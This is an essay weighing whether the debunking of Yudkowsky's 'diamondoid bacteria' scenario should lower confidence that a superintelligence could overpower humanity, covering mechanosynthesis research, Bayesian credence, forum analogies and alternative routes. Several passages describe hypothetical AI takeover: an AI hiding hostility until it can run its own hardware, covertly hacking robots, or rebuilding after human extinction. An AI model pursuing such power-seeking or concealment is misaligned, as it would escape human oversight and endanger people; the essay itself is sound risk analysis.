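# Whether debunking a flagship AI takeover scenario should lower confidence in AI catastrophe

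## The nanotechnology scenario and the case against it

Some researchers believe that a superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, could overpower humanity. For years, their best-known scenario was one in which the AI uses nanotechnology to build microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the air and kill everyone. In September 2023, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal argued at length that the usual version of this scenario was implausible. Some readers thought its failure exposed overconfidence about what a superintelligence could do. Others thought that refuting one example did not weaken the argument, since a superintelligence might find another way. The question is whether the failure of such an example should lower confidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, and by how much.

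### Yudkowsky's scenario

The scenario comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would very probably kill everyone. In June 2022 he published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gives 43 points in support of that view. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities about as broad as a human's.) Point 2 opens with the general claim that a sufficiently intelligent system with some reasonable channel for influencing the world would not find it hard to gain overwhelming power that no longer depended on human infrastructure.

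In the example, the AI gets access to the internet and emails DNA sequences to one of the many firms that make proteins to order. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know the client is an AI to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins assemble into a primitive factory, which builds "diamondoid bacteria" that run on sunlight and copy themselves using carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. The bacteria spread around the world on the jet stream, get into people's bloodstreams, and strike on a timer.

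Yudkowsky had been telling versions of this story for about a decade. In *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (2013), he used it to explain why a superintelligence would not bother to earn money. In that version, the mail-order proteins form an artificial ribosome (ribosomes build proteins in cells), which the AI controls with sound. The ribosome makes a second generation of tools, which makes a third, which makes diamondoid machinery. Even then, he said he often used the story as an illustration. It might be called a showcase example, the concrete scenario that advocates of a general claim most often offer to make it believable.

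One step in the scenario requires the AI to predict how a given protein will fold. Early critics doubted that even a superintelligence could do this without absurd amounts of computing power, but Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem in 2020, as Yudkowsky points out.

Yudkowsky says he chose nanotechnology, out of everything a superintelligence might try, because people had already analyzed in some detail what it could do at a minimum, and "those lower bounds are sufficient to carry the point." A lower bound here is something a superintelligence could do at the very least, even if it finds better options. Much of the analysis goes back to the engineer Eric Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems*. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go through it in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a web supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Drexler preferred designs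 he could analyze to designs that would work best. For instance, his computers use sliding diamond rods because these were easier to reason about in 1992 than electronics at that scale. Even so, he arrived at tiny factories that could double in number every hour. Robert Freitas, who built on Drexler's work, later calculated that micrometer-sized machines running on sunlight and air could black out the sky in under three days.

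These calculations are about what physics permits. They don't cover how anyone would get from existing tools to the first such machine, a distinction Yudkowsky and Soares accept. Their best guess is that a superintelligence could do it, because they think the work is mostly intellectual and the testing need not take very long. Titotal's investigation was largely about how hard it has proved so far to develop such machines from existing tools.

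### Titotal's investigation

Titotal runs nanoscale simulations for a living but claims no special expertise in this area, and so consulted Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had attempted some of the key experiments. There is no scientific literature on "diamondoid bacteria", a phrase Yudkowsky seems to have coined in 2021. The nearest real research program is diamond mechanosynthesis.

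Diamondoid nanotechnology means hypothetical self-replicating machines built atom by atom from diamond or a similarly stiff material. (Most chemists use "diamondoid" only for a family of small cage-shaped hydrocarbons.) The machines would be built by mechanosynthesis, in which a tool holds a reactive fragment and presses it against the exact spot where it should bond. Ordinary chemistry instead mixes molecules in a liquid or gas and relies on the right ones colliding. Yudkowsky and Soares compare ordinary chemistry to shaking a bag of LEGO bricks and mechanosynthesis to placing each brick by hand. Proponents hope that repeating mechanosynthesis enough times could produce a "nanofactory" able to make many things, including another nanofactory.

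In the early 2000s, Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration to pursue this. They planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, then assemble complex structures, then run many assembly operations in parallel, all by 2023. They aimed to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, every publication on the project's list was theoretical or computational.

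Titotal worked through one of those papers in detail. It covers placing a dimer, two bonded carbon atoms, on a diamond surface and withdrawing the tool, which is about the simplest operation there is. Nothing at this scale can grip and let go. Titotal compares the task to that of a bricklayer who has to glue a hand to the brick, glue the brick to the wall, and then rip the hand free. In the simulation, bonding the dimer to the surface released about 3 electronvolts, roughly the energy of one chemical bond. Pulling the tool off and leaving the dimer behind then took about 5. Pulling the tool off with the dimer still attached took less, since that only undoes the previous step. In simulated attempts, the dimer failed to stay on the surface four times out of five with a germanium tip and every time with a silicon tip. The calculations also showed that two loaded tips would fuse if they met,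 and that a tip could tear hydrogen atoms off its neighbor and ruin itself, which are both problems for a factory with vast numbers of tips working side by side.

The same researchers later revised the four-in-five figure, though the theoretical question remained unsettled. Peng, Freitas, Merkle and colleagues (2006), in *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III*, simulated the same kind of operation with a more demanding method that tracks the atoms' motion step by step. They used over 100,000 processor hours on a 200-atom surface, according to the Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface*, and the germanium tip placed the dimer successfully at both room temperature and 80 kelvin. Titotal mentions this result and finds it odd that the atoms end up in the higher-energy arrangement every time, but admits to not knowing enough about how such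 simulations handle mechanical force to judge it. One reader replied that the earlier paper probably neglected vibrational energy, which could reverse its result.

The laboratory work went worse. Moriarty had publicly criticized these proposals before he joined the project, and in 2008 his group set out to try the chemistry on real diamond. They gave up on diamond after ten months, having obtained only a few blurry images of its surface. An atomic force microscope scans a surface with a very sharp tip, which has to stay sharp at the atomic scale. On silicon, researchers can fairly easily restore a damaged tip by applying a voltage pulse or pushing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the group had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there, and bring it back. Without a clear image of the surface, they also couldn't tell whether a dimer had landed on it. The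 group had more success with silicon, where they made a tiny mechanical switch out of surface atoms.

Titotal's estimate was that nanofactories would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if they ever arrived. Moriarty agreed that Yudkowsky's scenario was a very long way off. (Titotal also dug up a 1999 forecast in which Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010.)

### What titotal did and did not show

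The investigation makes a good case that human researchers had barely begun work on diamondoid nanotechnology by 2023, and that the obstacles were the kind theorists tend to overlook. The one experimental team on the project never got past imaging the surface, and few people who repeated the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" probably knew this before reading the investigation.

Titotal does not show that such machines are impossible, and says outright that this is very hard to prove of any technology that breaks no law of physics. Titotal also does not rule out a different material, and guesses that if nanofactories of Drexler's kind are possible at all, they will be made of something other than diamondoid, because there are so many other materials.

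Only a short passage near the end deals with superintelligence. The discussion of how AI might speed up the research covers roughly the following decade and assumes no "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. For more advanced AI, titotal argues that experiments would slow the work down. Accurate quantum simulations take days or weeks even on supercomputers. People have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last attempt failed, and an automated laboratory that replaced them would take years to build. These are sensible reasons to doubt that a superintelligence could do the job quickly and in secret, but they are guesses about a kind of research nobody has seen, and titotal tells readers to be especially skeptical of them. The 60-year figure does not apply here because it assumes research at the pace of 2023.

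Titotal was more specific in the comments. One commenter asked readers to imagine a million superintelligences working together, with a nation of obedient humans to help them. Titotal doubted that this would ever happen, and guessed that even then they could not invent nanotechnology within a year using the resources available on Earth. Titotal gave a self-copying factory made of diamondoid a probability of 0 to 10 percent. With any material allowed, titotal thought it more than 95 percent likely that some self-replicator more impressive than bacteria and viruses is possible in principle, but did not know how much more impressive it could be.

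The commenter gave a diamondoid nanofactory a probability of about 5 percent and some very powerful nanofactory-like thing about 50 percent, which the commenter called a wild guess. So the critic and the defender nearly agreed on the example as Yudkowsky had worded it, but disagreed about how much a superintelligence could achieve by other means and how soon. Yudkowsky has mostly stopped using the word "diamondoid".

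Another reader complained that the post was presented as a response to worries about AI but mostly discussed human research. Titotal replied that it was an investigation of one proposed method of killing people, and denied ever claiming that it debunked AI risk as a whole.

### Experiments in 2026

Newer work overturns part of the technical verdict. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026), Cowie, Deimert and colleagues at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, including Freitas and Merkle, used a small cage molecule containing germanium to place carbon dimers on hydrogen-coated silicon. They succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts (93 percent) and extended some of the dimers into four-carbon chains. In 2023 titotal could fairly write that depositing a single dimer had proved too hard, but that is no longer true, at least on silicon.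 The result also weakens titotal's argument from energy. By the team's calculations, the carbon's bond to the silicon was very slightly weaker than its bond to the cage molecule, yet the carbon nearly always stayed on the silicon.

A nanofactory remains very far away. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) deposited carbon on bare silicon in only 107 of 197 attempts, and unpredictable outcomes limited their planned structures to about five steps. Both teams deposited their carbon in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, close to absolute zero, and used up one tool molecule per dimer. The largest carbon pattern Cowie and colleagues show has 18 atoms, while one simple gear in Drexler's style has about 3,500. Neither team worked on diamond or built anything that could copy itself.

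### Three claims

People arguing about titotal's post often switch between claims that need separate treatment. The narrowest claim is that a superintelligence could build diamondoid nanotechnology, more or less as Yudkowsky describes, and kill everyone with it.

The capability claim is the broader claim that a superintelligence could find *some* route to overpowering humanity. Diamondoid nanotechnology is one such route, and an engineered virus would be another. A route need not involve killing anyone, because takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes.

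The catastrophe claim says that AI will cause human extinction or permanent loss of control. It assumes the capability claim, and also that AI systems will end up with goals that lead them to use their power in this way and that people will fail to prevent or stop it. Most of the other points in "AGI Ruin", such as the difficulty of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, concern these further premises.

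If the example works, the capability claim is true, since one working route is enough. The reverse does not hold. A person can think the example almost certainly fails and the capability claim almost certainly true, with no inconsistency. In terms of probability, a claim can never be more likely than something that follows from it, so

P(the example works) ≤ P(capability claim)

P(catastrophe claim) ≤ P(capability claim)

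These inequalities set only wide limits. Cutting the probability of the example from 50 percent to 5 does not by itself determine how much the probability of the capability claim should change. Working that out also requires a rule for learning from evidence.

### Credence and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.8 is as confident that it will rain as they would be of drawing a red ball at random from an urn with 80 red balls and 20 white ones.

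Bayes' rule says how a credence should change when evidence comes in. Write H for the claim and E for the evidence:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The bar means "given", so P(H | E) is the credence in the claim after learning the evidence.

Suppose a woman has lost her keys. She is 80 percent confident that they are in her apartment, and otherwise she left them at work. If they are in the apartment, there is a 40 percent chance that they are in her coat, where she usually leaves them. She searches the coat thoroughly and finds nothing. The probability of finding it empty was 0.6 if the keys are in the apartment and 1 if they are at work, so overall it was 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68. Her confidence that the keys are in the apartment should therefore fall from 80 percent to 0.8 × 0.6 / 0.68, or about 71 percent, and she should keep looking at home.

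The same calculation is quicker with odds. Her starting odds were 4 to 1 in favor of the apartment. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, which here is 0.6 / 1 = 0.6. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 2.4 to 1, or about 71 percent again. A ratio of 1 would have left her credence unchanged, and a ratio above 1 would have raised it.

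The evidence bearing on the capability claim is that its showcase example looks implausible on close inspection. The likelihood ratio compares how probable this finding was if a superintelligence could find some way to overpower humanity with how probable it was if no such way exists. Titotal's post estimates neither probability.

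## The view that the failure should lower confidence

In the comments on titotal's post at LessWrong, the online forum Yudkowsky founded, one reader dismissed the problems with diamondoid, writing that heavily engineered bacteria could also copy themselves and kill everyone. Another commenter thought people should be warier of that kind of substitution, and explained why with a story about a ship.

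### The ship and the boilers

Alice warns ten times that a ship will sink because its boilers are about to explode. Bob, who knows about steel and thermodynamics, explains why the boilers are sound. Alice accepts this but says the ship will sink anyway because it will hit a sandbar. The commenter grants that Alice could still be right, but argues that because she has changed her reason and kept her conclusion, her listeners should believe the conclusion at least somewhat less than before.

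Alice brought up the sandbar only after Bob had spoken. If she had known of good evidence for a sandbar all along, she would probably have mentioned it earlier, so her new reason is likely to be weaker than the old one seemed. She may also be someone who would have named another danger whatever Bob had found, in which case the passengers learn very little from her naming one.

The repetition strengthens the case for lowering confidence. Someone who gives the same reason ten times presumably thinks it is her best one, and she has had ten chances to ask an engineer about it. Passengers who grew more worried each time they heard it were counting one argument several times.

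The commenter adds that the adjustment should be larger if Alice founded the group that is warning about the ship. The comment doesn't explain why, but one reason is that the other members have probably taken some of their confidence from her. If ten of them agree that the ship will sink, that is worth less than ten separate opinions. The same may be true of Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. (How far the episode counts against his judgment in general depends on the rest of his record.)

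The analogy doesn't fit the real case perfectly. Another reader, not Yudkowsky, switched to bacteria, and Yudkowsky had described the story as an illustration as early as 2013. One commenter objected that the original warning had been about sabotage, and that blowing up the boilers was one way to do it. The analogy's author thought this changed little. If someone says that a lone saboteur will sink the ship, and whenever asked how, answers that the saboteur will blow up the boilers, then learning that he can't do that is still some evidence that the ship is safe from him.

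The exchange about bacteria also shows why a replacement scenario can deserve less trust than the original. Diamondoid nanotechnology at least came with a book of calculations that a physicist could check. One reader doubted that the bacteria would escape detection, or that anyone could make their timing reliable enough. A commenter said that explaining which bacteria would be dangerous was too dangerous. Someone then claimed to know a way to stop any engineered bacteria, but refused to reveal it for the same reason. There may be good reasons for such secrecy, and one reader suggested showing the arguments privately to a skeptic whom both sides trusted.

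### Ten failed examples

A defender of Yudkowsky rewrote the story so that the saboteur was MacGyver, a television hero who can improvise his way out of anything, and saw no measurable reason to change the estimate. The person who proposed the analogy responded to this version with two more arguments.

Suppose the people who think MacGyver can sink the ship pick ten plausible ways he could do it, and none of them would work. The commenter finds it hard to believe that anyone should be exactly as confident afterward. The group chose these ten because they were the clearest, so any other ways are ones they found less convincing or hadn't thought of. If ten failures should lower confidence, one should presumably lower it by a smaller amount.

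The claim about all ten is hard to dispute. The step from ten to one has some merit but is less secure. Someone who learned of the failures one at a time and kept the same confidence after each would end with their original confidence, so at least one of the failures has to lower it. However, the first need not account for a tenth of the total drop, or for any particular share, because that depends on how the ten ways are related.

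The commenter also imagines a world in which nobody had ever offered an example. When asked how MacGyver could sink the ship, his believers say that nobody needs to know how, because his talent for improvising is enough. The commenter would find them less convincing than believers who could describe a way, and expects that most of us would too. If so, believers who did offer an example should lose some of that extra credibility when it is debunked.

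Suppose a woman is 40 percent confident that a superintelligence could overpower humanity, then goes up to 50 percent because she hears the nanotechnology story and finds it technically credible. If she later learns that the story doesn't work, she can't reasonably stay at 50, because the extra ten points depended on it. She may even end up below 40, since she now knows that people who had looked for a convincing example came up with a bad one. A man who was at 50 percent for other reasons, and never paid attention to the story, has no such increase to undo.

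So the argument applies mostly to people who found the example persuasive. There were probably many of them, since Yudkowsky presented it as enough to establish his point and people repeated it for years.

### Was the method too generous?

A more far-reaching argument is that the failure casts doubt on how Yudkowsky arrived at the example. He presented it as a lower bound, and being wrong about a minimum is worse than being wrong about a guess. If an engineer says a bridge will carry at least 40 tons and it turns out to be unsafe at 10, people will want to recheck her other bridges, because she probably used the same method on them. They would have less reason to if she had said only that it might carry 40.

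Yudkowsky relies on the AI's intelligence to get from what physics permits to what an AI could actually build, and that is the step to recheck. If he overestimates what intelligence can do, the error will affect other routes to takeover as well.

*Contra EY*, a LessWrong post by a first-time contributor, made this objection a week after "AGI Ruin" and more than a year before titotal's investigation. It grants that an AI would be far smarter than people and could work around the clock, but disputes the unstated assumption that the AI could invent something radically new without trial and error. Famously quick projects, such as the P-80 fighter that Lockheed designed and built in 143 days, drew on decades of earlier work. New technologies took much longer. By the post's count, it took 27 years to get from the Wright brothers' first efforts to a mass-produced airplane, 36 from the first synthetic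 mRNA vaccines to a mass-produced one, and 40 from relativity to the atomic bomb. Until the AI has its nanomachines, it needs people to run its experiments, so the post predicts a similar delay of 30 years or more, however smart the AI is.

The same objection applies to other routes. An AI that wanted a robot army would need much better batteries and far more robots. Hacking a factory wouldn't be enough either, because people have to retool even highly automated factories for each new product and keep them supplied. If the post is right, many routes become less likely at once, so an argument about method can justify a larger drop in confidence than the ship analogy does.

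The historical figures are weak evidence, however. Factories built tens of thousands of airplanes during the First World War, within 15 years of the Wrights' first powered flight. The atomic bomb came less than seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission. Much of the delay in the post's list came from waiting for money, demand or a missing idea rather than from unavoidable experiments. Even if the delay is real, an AI might spend it working openly with people who trust it.

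A commenter on titotal's post who runs a molecular nanotechnology company gave a better argument for the same conclusion. Simulating these reactions accurately requires methods whose computation grows with the seventh power of the system's size, so doubling the number of electrons multiplies the work by 128. Less demanding methods often have errors larger than the energy differences that matter. AlphaFold learned from a very large collection of protein structures that laboratories had already measured, but nobody has comparable measurements for diamondoid machine parts. An AI could therefore come up with many models that fit the existing data and have no way to tell which is right. The commenter compared this to guessing how many fingers someone is holding behind their back, where a billion years of thought would not help. The commenter does not think nanotechnology is impossible, but expects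 it to take years of laboratory work, whether a human or a machine is in charge.

Another commenter was much more optimistic about what thinking could achieve. The commenter guessed that 10,000 of the best engineers, with perfect memories and a billion years to think but limited computing power and almost no experiments, might have a 40 percent chance of success. The commenter was relying on a rule of thumb that if physics permits something, sufficient intelligence has a reasonable chance of achieving it, perhaps 50 percent.

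Titotal's history of the field gives some reason to doubt that rule. Freitas and Merkle knew the theory as well as anyone, but their project still stalled at its first experimental step. People who reason from theory about what a superintelligence could build may be making the same mistake. But a superintelligence might not get stuck where humans did, so the supposed minimum is now doubtful but not refuted. The 2026 experiments on silicon partly support both sides, since they showed that carbon dimers can be placed reliably, but it took laboratory work to find that out.

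José Luis Ricón expresses a similar doubt about prediction in *Set Sail For Fail?*, on his blog Nintil. He remarks that even Yudkowsky's minimum will sound preposterous to many people, and he quotes a scenario in which an AI throws cupcakes at a puppy and, through a series of apparent accidents, sets off a civil war in Brazil. Ricón accepts that software can be exploited in surprising ways. In 2021, for instance, researchers found that attackers could take over a phone through an obsolete image format. But he doesn't believe that anyone, however intelligent, could predict a society's behavior that precisely.

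Ricón suspects that people have examined so few scenarios closely partly because of an idea Yudkowsky calls Vingean uncertainty. The idea is that we can be confident a very intelligent system will reach its goal even if we don't know how, much as a beginner can be sure of losing to a Go program without foreseeing its moves. Someone who assumes the AI will always find a way has little reason to check any particular one. That might help explain why nobody in the field looked closely at "diamondoid bacteria" for so long.

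### Inflated estimates elsewhere

If people who worry about extinction tend to overestimate its possible causes, we should see the same error outside nanotechnology. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that we do in his long blog series "Exaggerating the Risks". Four parts deal with climate change, three with a report by Joseph Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power, and several with biological threats.

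*Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023) challenges the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, in *The Precipice*, of a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Thorstad looks for an argument for this number in Ord's chapter and finds mostly familiar facts. Ord describes a Soviet weapons program with 9,000 scientists and more than a dozen secret laboratories. He leaves out that, according to an expert Thorstad quotes, the program never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of even one battle. Ord also asks what will happen once a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked people with nerve gas, is able to create a pandemic. Thorstad replies that asking this question doesn't amount to an argument, and that the cult wasn't trying to destroy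 humanity.

Thorstad concludes from the series that estimates of existential risk can be too high by orders of magnitude and that the evidence for them is sometimes very slim. He also complains of a "regression to the inscrutable". That phrase would fit Alice's move from boilers, which anyone could inspect, to a sandbar nobody had seen.

This is only indirect evidence about Yudkowsky's example. Ord is a different author writing about a different danger, and Thorstad chose cases in which he thought the estimates were exaggerated. Even if Ord hasn't justified 1 in 30, the true figure may not be far lower. Some of Thorstad's points are also open to challenge. He questions Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics by saying that nobody would expect an existential catastrophe from 10,000 reruns of COVID-19. Steven Byrnes replied that the reruns should be of natural pandemics in general,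 some of which might be far deadlier.

Titotal (2026) makes a mathematical version of the complaint in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*. Suppose one threat has a 0.25 percent chance of destroying humanity and another has a 1 percent chance. A researcher estimates the smaller threat at 2 percent and the larger at 1.1 percent, so the smaller one looks more dangerous only because of the error. This is an example of the optimizer's curse, in which the highest of several uncertain estimates is likely to be too high. Titotal simulated a researcher who ranks 100 threats and whose estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth about two-thirds of the time. The median overestimate for the top threat was a factor of about 60,000.

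As titotal stresses, that number is highly uncertain. The model also starts by assuming that only one threat in 100,000 has a true probability above 1 percent, which people who think AI is unusually dangerous would reject.

The curse should also apply to takeover scenarios. Advocates who choose the most convincing of many poorly understood routes will tend to choose one they have overrated. This is a good reason to distrust a showcase example, but it also makes the example's failure weaker evidence against the other routes, which are probably less overrated.

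### Why outright dismissal does not follow

The commenter with the ship analogy asked for some reduction in confidence, but said it need not be large. Others have gone much further. According to titotal, Émile Torres, a prominent critic of effective altruism (a movement that has taken up AI risk as a major cause), called the idea of diamondoid bacteria "patently ridiculous" and gave it as a reason to dismiss AI risk. A LessWrong commenter reported seeing several social media posts rejecting the whole case for AI risk, largely because the posters thought Yudkowsky was making crazy leaps about nanotechnology. *Critical review of The Precipice* points out that Ord had advised advocates not to exaggerate, because people already tend to dismiss talk of existential risk as hyperbole.

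Losing confidence in AI catastrophe because a flagship scenario was debunked is understandable but mistaken. If an inspector checks a ship's boilers but not its hull, nobody would conclude from his report that the ship can't sink. By Bayes' rule, dropping from 50 percent to 1 percent on the claim that a superintelligence could overpower humanity implies a likelihood ratio of 1 to 99. To justify that, someone would have to think that if the claim were true, there was at most about a 1 percent chance that the best-known scenario would look implausible to a physicist. That is very hard to believe, because people choose examples for vividness and often get the details of future technology wrong even when they are right about its importance.

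That the phrase sounds ridiculous doesn't help much either. Titotal needed simulation papers and an experimentalist's help to find out what was wrong with the idea, and even then did not rule it out.

Ricón answers the dismissers more directly, by granting them nearly everything. He assumes that nanotechnology can't go beyond what biology already does, that AI can't improve itself much, and that it can't manipulate people any better than the most skilled con artist. He then imagines a version of Google in which all the employees share their thoughts, remember whatever they like and think 100 times faster. He thinks such an organization could threaten humanity's survival, given enough time. He presents this as an analogy and assumes that the AI has a harmful goal, so at most the argument supports the capability claim. But anyone who rejects that claim needs to answer the argument, and the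 problems with diamondoid don't answer it. Ricón used to think AI would not be dangerous, because he doubted the abilities that the usual scenarios required. He changed his mind after considering what an AI could do without them.

Many people who doubt the example take a similar position. Mikola Lysenko, commenting on titotal's post, found the nanobot scenario very implausible on technical grounds but was still worried about AI in general. Thorstad has criticized high estimates, but he told a reader that even a 1 percent chance of extinction this century should be frightening on many moral views, including his own.

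## The view that the capability argument is untouched

The reader who objected to the ship analogy thought that Alice's original theory was sabotage, and that she named the boilers only because people kept asking how anyone could sabotage a ship. Both theories predict that the ship will sink, but different arguments support them. An expert on steel can tell whether the boilers are sound without knowing anything about the saboteur.

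### MacGyver's ship

The reader who put MacGyver on board did so in a parody of "AGI Ruin". Alice publishes the 43-point "MacGyver Ruin: A List of Lethalities". In point 2, she says she usually uses exploding boilers as her example because people have analyzed them in detail and they are enough to make the point. Bob writes a long reply about boilers and admits near the end that he is only guessing about MacGyver. After reading it, the reader is less confident that the boilers will explode but still 56.4 percent confident that the ship will sink.

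When asked whether this meant no change or a small one, the reader said nobody, themselves included, could measure the change. It would have to be at least 0.1 percentage points to be measurable. The reader then asked how large a reduction the other side had in mind.

A limit of 0.1 points is very strict. By Bayes' rule, a fall from 56.4 to 56.3 percent corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 0.996, so to stay within the limit, the reader has to think Bob's findings were at least 99.6 percent as likely if MacGyver can sink the ship as if he can't. If each failure changed the estimate by this little, the reader would still be above 55 percent after MacGyver's ten best methods had all failed, which seems too high.

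The reader is right that people don't know their own credences to a tenth of a point. Someone whose confidence is somewhere between 50 and 60 percent might not notice a drop of one or two points. But such a drop can still be real, and several of them would eventually add up to a noticeable one.

### Winning without knowing the moves

Another commenter in the same discussion proposed chess as a better analogy. Suppose a woman predicts that MacGyver will play a particular ten-move sequence from a certain position and be winning at the end of it. She tries to prove it by playing the position herself, and loses. Should anyone who expected MacGyver to win now change their mind?

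Suppose a chess player proposes ten moves that a much stronger player could use to win from some position, and she loses when she tries them. Defenders of the capability claim can say this shouldn't make her less confident that he would win, because her loss mostly shows that she can't find his moves. But if those ten moves were her reason for thinking the position was good, she should now be less sure that it is. How much this matters depends on the position. If the two sides are even, a far stronger player will almost certainly win anyway. If he starts without his queen, the result depends on how much his skill can make up for, and the failed line is some evidence about that.

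Yudkowsky's idea of Vingean uncertainty is a more careful version of the defenders' answer. It is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whose editor rejected his attempt at a story about a human with amplified intelligence and told him that nobody could write it. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped start, explains the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion. Its programmers expected it to win, but they couldn't have predicted its exact moves without being able to play as well as it did.

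The entry then describes a man playing against Deep Blue who writes down, before each of its turns, how likely he thinks each legal move is. If there are 20 moves and he has no idea which it will make, he gives each one 5 percent. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using his probabilities. His predictions for the next move are the same for both programs, yet he expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move he thought unlikely, he should think his own chances are worse, because the move is probably stronger than he realized, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

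If this is right, confidence that a superintelligence would overpower humanity doesn't have to come from adding up imagined scenarios. Diamondoid bacteria were also a human's suggestion for what the AI might do, so the failure of that scenario is more like the woman losing her demonstration game than like Deep Blue losing a match.

Arbital accepts that this kind of confidence can fail in a domain so simple that people already know the best strategy. Its entry *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basics. The real world is much more complicated, and the entry compares our position to that of 11th-century people trying to cool a house. They might think of running river water over the walls, but they wouldn't recognize a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they wouldn't know the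 facts that make it work.

The air conditioner is a good example of a solution nobody could have guessed, but the sketch wouldn't have cooled the house, because nobody in the 11th century could make a compressor or supply it with electricity. Titotal's point about slow experiments similarly concerns the AI's starting position, which could be bad even for a brilliant player. A normal chess game starts out roughly even, but nobody knows whether a contest between a superintelligence and humanity would. The trouble with diamondoid is at least weak evidence that some of the AI's intelligence would be hard to use.

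### The case for catastrophe without nanotechnology

In April 2023 Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, published "The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin", a shorter case than "AGI Ruin". It gives ten reasons, and nanotechnology comes up only in the tenth, as a job people might give to an AI.

Bensinger starts with an AI that can do science and engineering across the board about as well as people can. He expects such a system to outperform humans immediately or very soon. Evolution never selected our ancestors for astrophysics, and we can barely multiply two long numbers in our heads. An AI could keep thousands of mathematical structures in mind at once, it could use more hardware, and engineers could optimize it specifically for science. Bensinger thinks any one of several advantages like these would be enough for it to outperform us. He points to Go, where AI went from unable to win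 a game against the weakest professionals to unbeatable within about a year.

Bensinger next considers a plan picked at random from all those that would achieve some extremely ambitious goal, such as running a working copy of a human brain on a computer. He thinks carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. Most plans that succeed at something so hard involve gathering resources and removing threats, and people use resources and could build a rival AI. He argues that current training methods produce systems more like these random plans than like a group of brilliant humans. He adds that nobody knows how to give such systems the intended goals, that complicated new software usually goes wrong in ways its makers didn't foresee, and that the world wasn't taking the problem seriously.

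None of the ten reasons depends on diamondoid bacteria, and most of them concern the other premises of the catastrophe claim. Bensinger's argument for the capability claim is less complete. He gives several reasons to expect an AI far better than humans at science, which he says would have a decisive advantage, but much less to show that it could turn that science into power before people could respond. Success at Go doesn't show this, because a Go program can win without building anything. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story was an attempt to show how it could happen, so without that story, defenders need another way to support this step.

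### Other routes

Many of them say that an AI could take over in many ways and needs only one of them to work. A LessWrong commenter called AI takeover "a highly disjunctive claim" for this reason. The commenter reasoned that a competent AI would not openly turn on people until it could keep its own computers running without them. At present that would take a global economy, because AI chips can't be made without one. But in a future where robots are common in homes and factories, a rogue AI could quietly hack many of them and use them all at once. The commenter also cited "What failure looks like", in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes humans losing control without mentioning nanotechnology or biology.

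Yudkowsky wanted his example to show that an AI could stop depending on human infrastructure. In another LessWrong discussion, a writer tried to show the same thing without exotic technology. In this scenario, all humans die, leaving one AI about as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. It has a chip, a solar panel and two robots that it controls remotely. The robots collect more chips and panels from empty houses and build more robots from scavenged parts. Each new chip runs another copy of the AI. Solar panels and chips can last for decades, so the AI has a long time to learn to make new ones. The writer suggests it could use a kind of chipmaking machine that is far easier to build than the ones industry uses but too slow to be profitable.

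The writer's opponent had argued that an AI that wrecked modern civilization before automating the economy would need at least 300 years before it could keep producing robots. The opponent objected that power generation would fail within two weeks, and the writer replied that the story included a solar panel for this reason. The opponent had missed the panel, and agreed that such an AI could rebuild, though slowly and painfully.

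This is a success for the many-routes defense, since a skeptic changed position on a specific point. But the story begins with everybody already dead, so it supports only the claim that an AI could survive afterward. The writer's suggestions for how it could kill everyone included hacking, bribery and engineered pandemics, and the details of these raise further problems. Listing many routes also doesn't answer the objection that slow experiments would delay many of them at once.

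### A million superintelligences

Another defense is that human failure is weak evidence about what superintelligences could do. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster then at OpenAI, made this case in the Effective Altruism Forum comments on titotal's investigation, *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023). One reader, who had studied materials science, said she would be surprised if this was the only threat that engineering problems made very unlikely in practice. Kokotajlo replied that the failure of an amateur's first guess was "very little evidence" about what a million superintelligences could do in a year. He expected them to produce many marvels, and thought Yudkowsky would have failed to guess how to build any of them. People in the 19th century could likewise have predicted heavier-than-air flight without knowing how to make an airplane.

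Kokotajlo thinks Yudkowsky's example would probably have failed whether or not the capability claim is true, which puts the likelihood ratio close to 1. This is a strong argument against a large drop in confidence. However, if Yudkowsky was always likely to get the method wrong, he should not have called it a lower bound.

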